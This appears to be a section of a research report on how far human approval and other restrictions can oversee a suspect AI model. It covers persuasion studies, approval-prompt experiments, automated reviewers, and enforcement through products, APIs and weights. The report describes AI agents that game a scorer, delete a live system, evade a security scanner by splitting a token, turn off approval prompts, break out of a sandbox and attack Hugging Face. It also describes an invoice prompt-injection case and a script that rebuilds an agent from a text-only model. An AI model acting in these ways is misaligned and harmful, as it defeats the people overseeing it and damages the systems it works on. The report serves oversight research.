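METR's investigation illustrates the second route. The records were far too long for its three investigators to read during six days at OpenAI, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but write that they had to defer to the model substantially.

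The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive.

METR saw no specific case in which the model lied, and these may all have been honest mistakes. But METR says it can't rule out deliberate deception and isn't confident that it would have noticed it. Taking away the model's tools would not have solved the problem, because the possible harm came from what people concluded from its summaries. An operator who asks a suspect model to diagnose a fault has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the repair to the online shop's payment program, the model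 could describe the dropped connections accurately but leave out a log showing that refunds also fail.

### How far can a model move someone's opinion?

A person who doubts a proposal will often ask the model to defend it. Researchers have measured how persuasive conversations with AI models can be, mostly on political questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 models told to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

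The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average version of the experiment, they moved people 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group, or 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

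Talking to a model changed people's views 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. If the same is true of technical decisions, a reviewer who discusses a bad proposal with a misaligned model may be more likely to accept it than one who reads only the model's summary.

In tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. The most effective of eight strategies was to concentrate on facts and evidence, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. A reviewer could therefore be misled by a long list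 of mostly true statements, especially without time to check them.

The newest models appear to be better persuaders than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with five groups of human persuaders, including professional political canvassers. Across 16,088 conversations, the models changed political attitudes more than the humans did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models could also persuade people to sign real petitions to the British government or other bodies.

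These studies show what models can do when told to persuade. Models seem willing to follow such instructions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models carried out the task in every conversation. The studies don't show how often a model would manipulate people without being asked. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier experiments didn't record how often models resorted to manipulative tactics.

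Reviewing an AI's work also differs from judging a political argument because some of the work can be tested. A developer can run a program to see whether it charges a customer twice, but no test settles a dispute about immigration. Persuasion is therefore probably a greater risk where the assistant gives advice on strategy, hiring or policy than where its output can be tested. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people would read long, fact-filled arguments outside a paid survey, but an approver has to read the model's explanations as part of the job.

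### Influence in everyday conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because they could rarely tell from a conversation what the person went on to believe or do.

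Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. The lower figure for software may not reassure a team with a suspect model, because the study looked at personal beliefs and values and didn't count faulty code.

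The distortion came more from agreement than from invented facts. The assistant most often confirmed what users already believed, such as that their relatives were conspiring against them, and many users kept asking for more confirmation. An approver who hopes a repair is finished could be influenced in the same way.

Some users also let the assistant write their messages to other people. In one pattern, they asked for romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next one. So the assistant's words reached the other person even though it was in suggestion-only mode and couldn't send anything itself. Some people later regretted messages they had sent and said they hadn't sounded like themselves.

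Sharma and colleagues found clear signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations with Claude, and on a distorted belief in 0.048%. They consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The study shows that an assistant can lead people into decisions they regret without pursuing an aim of its own, since nothing in the study suggests that Claude had one.

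### Overreach, gaming and concealed aims

How much approval helps depends on how the model is misaligned. Three kinds of misalignment require different things from the approver, though an operator often can't tell them apart.

A model may overreach while trying to help. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. A model like this has no reason to hide what it is doing. With per-action approval, someone would have seen the deletion before it happened, and in suggestion-only mode a person would have had to do the deleting. Approval protects best against this kind of misalignment, although people still accept a good deal of overreach when it looks useful, as Yan's participants did.

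A model may instead game the measure of its success. During training, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and submitted it, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating increased over the training that led to the Hugging Face incident. Per-action approval could expose such a shortcut, because the person would see the agent opening files it was not supposed to open, while someone who reviewed only the finished library would see a working program.

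Adding an approver also changes how success is measured. If a task counts as done when a person approves it, a model that games its measure of success has a reason to produce whatever gets approved. Both investigations of the break-in found that the agents put a lot of effort into misleading the automated scorer and very little into misleading people. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents in that test thought a program would decide whether they passed. They might have behaved differently if they had expected a person to decide.

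Training a model on people's approvals could make this worse, because the model learns from their mistakes as well as their good judgements. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

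The third possibility is that the model has a concealed aim that its users don't share. Requiring approval can still stop such a model from taking actions that people recognise as harmful. It does much less about faulty work and slanted advice, since the model has a reason to make both look ordinary. Months of good work wouldn't rule out a concealed aim, because the model might behave well until it had an opportunity worth taking. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were mostly gaming a test and described their plans openly in their written reasoning, so their conduct is weak evidence about how a model with a concealed aim would behave under supervision.

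### The chance of catching a harmful proposal

Suppose that a person refuses each harmful proposal with probability *d*, and that each decision is independent of the others. If the model makes *k* harmful proposals, the chance that the person refuses at least one is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*

and the chance that the person refuses all of them is *d*^*k*.

In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If a person refuses each harmful proposal with that probability (*d* = 0.136), a single proposal gets through 86% of the time. But if the model makes ten, all ten get through 23% of the time (0.864^10), so the person refuses at least one 77% of the time. The table also includes *d* = 0.45, the share of silent defects that Dissanayake's participants caught, and *d* = 0.9, for a hypothetical reviewer.

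| Chance of refusing each proposal | Number of proposals | Chance of refusing at least one | Chance of refusing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 13.6% | 10 | 77% | About 2 in a billion |
| 45% | 10 | 99.7% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 35% |

If a model makes ten harmful proposals, a reviewer who refuses 90% of such proposals would still approve at least one of the ten 65% of the time. As the model makes more harmful proposals, people become much more likely to notice something wrong but much less likely to prevent all the harm. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of harmful proposals would approve an average of about six before refusing one.

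### Why ten chances are worth less than they seem

The 77% depends on the decisions being independent, and they probably aren't. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that every tester had a 13.6% chance of refusing, or that 13.6% would always refuse and the rest never would. In the second case, a randomly chosen approver who saw ten harmful proposals would still have only a 13.6% chance of catching any of them. The truth is probably somewhere in between. If half of all approvers refused 25% of harmful proposals and the other half refused 2.2%, the average would still be 13.6%, but a randomly chosen approver would catch at least one of ten only 57% of the time.

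An approver also tends to make the same decision on similar proposals. A developer who can't read database instructions will miss the tenth harmful one for the same reason as the first. Tiredness may matter too. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts had a 5% refusal rate, and at that rate the chance of catching at least one of ten harmful proposals falls to 40%.

A misaligned model would also choose its own proposals and could see which ones people had refused, so a value of *d* measured on one set of proposals may not apply to those the model selects.

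Some of these effects can also help the reviewer. Someone who catches a harmful proposal may examine the next ones more carefully, which would raise *d*, but only if they realise that the proposal was harmful.

### When a catch looks like an ordinary mistake

Yan's participants refused about 6% of the harmless actions that their task required. Suppose a model makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the approver refuses 6% of the harmless ones and 13.6% of the harmful ones. The approver will refuse about 59 harmless requests and one or two harmful ones. Someone reading a log of only the refusals would see little sign that anything was wrong.

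A harmful change may also look like a bug. If a reviewer notices that the payment repair mishandles refunds, they will probably ask the model to correct it and carry on. Aligned models often make such mistakes too, so one faulty change is weak evidence of bad intent. Rejecting the change prevents that harm, but the model keeps its position and can propose another.

People can mistake serious warnings for ordinary problems. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the Hugging Face attack began, a security tool alerted OpenAI to an agent's suspicious scanning of its internal network. Staff traced the scanning to the same cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI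 fixed the flaw the agents had used and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says in its report that its incident-response leaders hadn't understood the significance of the agents' communication.

OpenAI had caught its agents at least twice before the attack. Both times, it dealt with the immediate problem and let the agents continue.

### One decisive act or many small ones

If a model needs only one approval to do serious damage, the chance of catching it eventually hardly matters. In the payment repair, a person has to approve the change to the database that holds every customer's purchases. An approver with a 13.6% refusal rate would let a harmful instruction in that change through 86% of the time, and catching a later one wouldn't restore the lost records.

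When harm takes many steps, people have more chances to stop it. A model that needed ten faulty changes accepted in a row would succeed 23% of the time, assuming each decision is independent. After refusing one change, the approver could also undo the earlier ones if they recognised the pattern. But small steps are usually harder to recognise than large ones, so *d* may be lower for each. Some harms also don't need every step to succeed. If a model slants ten pieces of advice and the user rejects one or two, the rest still influence the user's decisions.

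The Hugging Face attack combined both patterns. The table of steps shows that an agent took five harmful steps before submitting its answer. If each step had needed one approval from someone with a 13.6% chance of refusing, a single agent would have had a 48% chance of completing all five. With 20 agents trying separately, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, and at least one approver would almost certainly have refused something. The outcome would then have depended partly on which came first. Stopping every copy of the model at the first refusal might have ended the attack early, but if OpenAI had blocked only that request, another agent could have carried on with a different approver.

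## Can human approval be made more reliable?

If people refuse only a small share of harmful proposals, an operator can try to raise that share or automate the decision. Researchers have tested several ways of changing what reviewers see and when they see it. Some software companies have instead begun to replace human approval with automated review.

### Asking only about the actions that matter

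The easiest way to make human approval more reliable is to ask for it less often. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" that compares each proposed action with written rules. The rules forbid some actions and automatically allow others, and a person decides on the rest. Whoever writes the rules considers whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

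In the repair to the online shop's payment program, such rules might leave a person only two of the 40 actions to review, changing the database and installing the new version. The reviewer could then spend 20 minutes on each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this approach by imagining two systems, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. A malicious action is more likely to get through the second system because the reviewer is approving actions out of habit by the time it arrives.

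Measurements suggest the benefit is smaller than this argument implies. Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, and Yan's participants were no stricter when they had fewer decisions to make.

People also disagree about which actions are risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Any set of rules will therefore exempt some actions that another competent reviewer would want to see. Rules based on reversibility are also weak against a suspect model. They would let through a file edit because it is easy to undo, but a harmful edit does its damage after someone installs the program. A reviewer would still need to examine the whole change before installation.

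### Showing what an action would do

Some requests for approval look harmless because the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

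Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
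| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the last prompt quoted the user's restriction and explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether sending it would break the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from rearranging them may be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. Rearranging made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest prompts.

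The better prompt takes more time and blocks some useful work. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 requests takes about nine hours, twice as long as with a short description. If ten of those requests were harmful, reviewers with the same error rates as in the experiment would refuse about eight of them, compared with four or five using the short description. But they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests, compared with about 80. Real reviewers might catch a smaller share of harmful requests, since these would be much rarer than in the experiment.

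For an operator with a suspect model, the most useful feature of this design is the separate recorder that supplies its facts, logging what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account. However, the recorder tracks where data goes, not whether code is correct. It could show that the payment repair alters customers' records but not that the new code mishandles refunds.

A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display that let users move between a summary of an agent's work and the detailed steps. The display increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. It put green checkmarks beside requirements that appeared to be met, and some of those checkmarks were mistaken.

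### Approving a plan

An agent can also describe everything it intends to do and wait for a person to approve the plan. In the payment repair, the person would make one decision instead of 40, early enough to question the diagnosis. People seem willing to object at this stage, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests.

Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. The agent may depart from the plan by mistake, and a misaligned model could leave a harmful step out of the plan it submits. The scaffold can enforce part of a plan, for instance by blocking edits to any file not listed in it. But the scaffold can't check whether an edit to a listed file does what was described in the plan, so someone still has to review the finished work.

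Users often review an agent's work only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents at the time worked from start to finish and left users to inspect the result. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% of practitioners said they reviewed changes step by step.

Changing when people give approval may reduce how often they encounter harmful actions more than it improves their judgement. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods for computer-use agents. The choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected those actions.

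### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Supervising an agent can help people avoid some manipulative website designs, but it can also narrow what they look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 kinds of these designs, such as pre-ticked boxes and misleading questions. It compared people who used the websites themselves with people who supervised an agent and could take over from it.

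Supervisors avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Tang and colleagues report that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but their table shows an improvement for ten, no change for four and a decline for two. Supervisors often escaped a trap without working out what was wrong, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. That is encouraging for an operator with a suspect model, because a person can refuse an action without diagnosing the model's motives.

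But supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. One participant never saw the other products on a page because the agent had already clicked on one. In this experiment, the websites were deceptive and the agent was trying to help. A misaligned model could deliberately steer its supervisor's attention away from the problem.

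One way to counter this is to have people form a judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

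When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Across the three designs meant to make people think, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the three designs recovered just under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

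The three designs' results didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. The designs also didn't improve accuracy over all the questions, which suggests that people also rejected a little more good advice. An operator worried about rare but serious harm might accept that tradeoff.

Before reading the model's explanation, a reviewer of the payment repair could write down the likely cause of the double charges and some tests that a sound repair should pass. This would take much of the time the model was supposed to save, so few teams would do it for every change.

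### Planted tests, rotation and second reviewers

An operator can measure reviewers' performance by planting requests that they should refuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this, along with a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed the limit, the operator slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who approves a planted request could be given a break, more training or other work. They also propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it.

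Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these measures. If a reviewer catches five out of ten planted requests, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. About 100 planted requests would narrow that to within ten points either way. The result would also apply only to the kinds of fault the operator thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without checking any better.

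A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each independently refuses 13.6% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, at least one will refuse about 25% of them. Two reviewers who each catch 45% would together catch about 70%. The gain is smaller if neither can read database instructions, or if each relaxes because the other is also checking. A second reviewer also doubles the reviewing time. That time would be hard to find at a firm like the one He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer's load had already doubled.

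Mitchell and colleagues also advise against giving the decision to anyone who benefits from approval. A developer with a deadline is therefore a poor choice to approve their own agent's work.

### Automated reviewers

The main alternative to human approval is an automated reviewer. Anthropic's version for Claude Code, called auto mode, ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then checks them against more than 20 rules that prohibit actions such as destroying shared data or sending secrets elsewhere. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

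On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage lowered that to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

An automated reviewer doesn't tire, because its weights don't change as it makes decisions. Anthropic found that its reviewer, unlike the human testers, blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted.

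Automated review is also fast and cheap. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 24 models on invented agent actions. When given examples of what each rule did and didn't forbid, one model caught 98% of violations, up from 89%, and interrupted 5% of harmless actions, down from 31%. With the examples, it typically took 0.12 seconds per request and cost 46 cents per thousand requests. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company with a commercial interest in such tools.

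### When the reviewer is related to the suspect model

An automated reviewer that catches mistakes and outside attacks may still fail to stop a misaligned model. Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes because it had examples of those. A reviewer built on the suspect model, or on a closely related one, may have learned the same unintended aim from the same training, or may fail to recognise the same kinds of harm. It could then approve the actions that the operator most needs it to block. Anthropic's posts report no test of how often an agent and its reviewer share a flaw.

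Wang and colleagues describe a similar circularity in defences against outsiders, where text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the reviewer. Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding web pages, files and other tool results from the reviewer. It also hides the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a dangerous action.

A more basic problem for an operator with a suspect model is that auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the reviewer, because people can examine those edits later. If the agent added a harmful line to the payment program, the reviewer would not check it, and finding it would still depend on human review.

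An operator can make shared flaws less likely by choosing a reviewer from another developer, or one that isn't a language model. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' display uses ordinary code to track data. When the software was also allowed to block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in six of 120 test runs instead of 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. But the software needs complete records. When some were missing, it detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

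Few permission systems address a misaligned model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 designs that let users set an agent's permissions. All but one were based on the assumption that the agent and its provider meant well, and the exception was intended to keep private data from the provider. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot, even when set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated check had inferred consent from the user's request. An operator who relies on human approval should test whether the product asks for it.

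Wang and colleagues found in April 2026 that none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether actions were safe, but Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code that August.

People's one remaining advantage is that they know what they meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a proposed change, for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The user could settle such a case by answering one question, so it makes sense for an automated reviewer to block clear dangers and refer doubtful cases to a person. It is uncertain how much this would help, because Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands the reviewer missed.

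### Does approval give false assurance?

An approval step that rarely stops anything may be worse than none if it persuades an operator to keep using a model they would otherwise have shut down. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a similar objection in 2022. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), he compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally couldn't do the oversight the policies assigned them. Green argued that such policies create a false sense of security, because they make it easier to adopt a faulty system and to blame the person overseeing it when something goes wrong.

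Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to approval, arguing that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight depends on, so approval becomes less reliable over time. Explanations may not help, because people seldom read them closely and may treat them as a starting point for their own judgement.

Their evidence for gradual decline is less direct than their evidence for poor checking. It includes a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a different task from approving an agent's actions for months. Skitka's students had no time to lose their skills, yet they often followed bad advice. So lost skill can't fully explain poor approval, and protecting people's skills probably wouldn't be enough to fix it.

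Experiments suggest that better design and staffing can partly restore people's judgement. Fuller information helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, and instructions to focus on security helped Braz and colleagues' reviewers. Both improvements were large, but many people still failed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures because they don't expect any one to be sufficient.

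The evidence on staffing is weaker, since rotation, rest and planted tests are mostly untested for coding agents. Until an operator has measured how reliable their own reviewers are, Green's objection is a good reason not to count approval as proof that a suspect model is safe to keep. The objection applies less to suggestion-only mode, which prevents the model from running commands even if the person is inattentive.

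### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classifies many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

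Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could give overseers a warning and a stop button without knowing whether they would notice a fault. Testing them with planted errors would give it some evidence.

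These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A coding agent that repairs an online shop's payment program would normally fall outside Article 14, so its operator would have to decide how much human oversight to require.

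## Can the restriction be enforced, and does it last?

A developer can reliably turn a suspect agent into an assistant only where the developer controls the scaffold, because the scaffold determines whether a requested action runs. That control depends on how people reach the model. Many use it in the developer's own products. Others use an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its replies. Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

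| Channel | Who controls the scaffold | What the developer can do | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own products | The developer | Remove tools, require approval, end unattended work | People approving or copying suggestions unread |
| API | The customer | Set terms, limit requests, filter replies, close accounts | A customer's program running the suggestions |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy | Warn users, offer a replacement | Any use of existing copies |

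### The developer's own products

A developer can enforce the restriction in its own products by disconnecting the suspect model's tools, or by removing the setting that automatically approves every action, for that model alone. If the product runs on users' computers, as many coding agents do, the developer also has to refuse requests from older versions of the product that still have the setting. The developer's staff need similar limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions new controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

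A model that keeps its tools may find a way around the restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for very long periods. When a security scanner blocked it for using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. Another time, it started a second session of OpenAI's coding agent with `--yolo`, an option that turns off approval prompts, though it could have done the job without that option. OpenAI judged the second incident low in severity, but if a suspect model did the same, one approved command could let it act without any further approval. Suggestion-only mode is easier to enforce because the model has no tools with which to start another session.

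### How a customer's scaffold rebuilds an agent

Suppose a developer removes the tool features from its API, so that the suspect model returns only text. A customer who wants an agent to repair the online shop's payment program can still build one:

1. The customer's program sends the model the goal and tells it to end each reply with one command between two agreed markers.
2. The model replies with an explanation and a command that searches the logs for repeated charges.
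3. The program finds the markers, extracts the command and runs it on the customer's computer.
4. The program adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back, asking for the next command.
5. The loop repeats until the model writes an agreed word for "finished".

A competent programmer can write a script in a few dozen lines that runs each command the model suggests, without anyone checking it, and sends back the output. The model's developer sees only a series of suggestions, and a person who asked for help with logs would receive much the same text. Training the model never to write commands, or filtering them out of its replies, would therefore make it far less useful to programmers who do check its advice.

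A customer can also have an agent built on an unrestricted model ask the suspect model what to do and carry out the answer. The suspect model then has no tools, but its decisions still take effect without a person's consent.

The rebuilt agent could be more dangerous than the one the developer withdrew. The instructions and software in OpenAI's commercial product made its models far less likely to attack infrastructure. A customer who writes a new scaffold loses such protections unless they build their own.

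### Terms, limits and refusal to serve

The developer's terms could require a person to approve every action, but the developer would then have to find the customers who break them. A scaffold leaves traces in its requests, which may arrive seconds apart and continue all night. Each request repeats the earlier record with a new result at the end. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that one instruction from a user led to about ten actions on average. A long run of requests without a new human instruction is therefore a reasonable sign of an agent.

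Some harmless uses look similar to an agent's activity. A company that has the model sort a million customer reviews will send requests all night, and a chat service may pass thousands of people's questions through one account. Customers who want to hide an agent can add pauses between its requests or divide them among several accounts.

A limit on requests reduces the scale of the problem but doesn't solve it. Under a limit of 400 requests a day, one account could still complete ten jobs the size of the payment repair each day without anyone approving the actions.

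For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls (requests to use a tool) that passed through its API. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but that it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A developer that used such a classifier to look for unsupervised agents would probably miss some.

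A developer enforcing the restriction could also wrongly accuse some customers of breaking it. Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed an agent's work later, inside the customer's own system, and it couldn't reliably link separate API requests into one session. If a customer's software has an "approve" button, the developer can't tell whether a person or a program is pressing it.

The surest way to enforce the restriction is to stop serving the suspect model through the API. This also takes the assistant away from API customers who would have followed the rules, although the developer can still offer it in a chat product without tools. Even there, a determined user could write a program that operates the chat page.

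A less drastic option is to serve only customers who accept extra conditions. After its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Those that run cyber evaluations in their own scaffolds should keep the model off the internet by default, state in the prompt what it may and may not do, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model exceeds those limits. A developer can discuss such conditions with a few partners, but it would struggle to check that thousands of API customers were meeting them.

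Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model's autonomy. Each copy runs without contacting the developer, and its owner can connect any tools they like. The developer can publish a warning and ask hosting companies to drop the model, but people who already have the weights can ignore both. OpenAI was able to quarantine the weights of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because it had never released them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models outside OpenAI, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

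### What companies did after incidents

Companies have withdrawn or narrowed autonomy after several incidents, but no company in the cases below kept a suspect model in use for months as an assistant that needed approval for every action.

| Case | What happened to autonomy | For how long | What brought it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | OpenAI withdrew it, then restored limited access | OpenAI gave no dates | New tests, more training and a monitor that can pause a session |
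| OpenAI's research after the July 2026 break-in | OpenAI quarantined one model and stopped or narrowed other models' use of tools | Two weeks for some training; longer for other work | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's tests and training, August 2026 | Anthropic paused the riskier work | Briefly for internal tests; several weeks for some training | Automatic blocking and stronger isolation |
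| Anthropic's internal evaluations, October 2026 | Anthropic narrowed it by cutting live web access | Still in force when reported | Not yet restored when reported |
| Amazon's coding agent, after December 2025 | Amazon narrowed access to live systems | No end date announced | Peer review became a condition of access |
| Cruise's robotaxis, 2023–24 | Cruise withdrew it, then allowed supervised driving | Until the robotaxi business closed | Driverless service never returned |

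The first case is the closest match among AI developers. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model's benchmark instructions said to post them on GitHub, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment it ran in) and posted the results to GitHub. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused all internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user whether to continue.

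OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This evidence comes from OpenAI alone, and the model returned as a monitored agent, not as an assistant.

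OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It responded more broadly to the break-in, stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, and staff then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

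OpenAI had another reason for these measures besides the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had judged an unreleased model, Astra, to present a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level of risk. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

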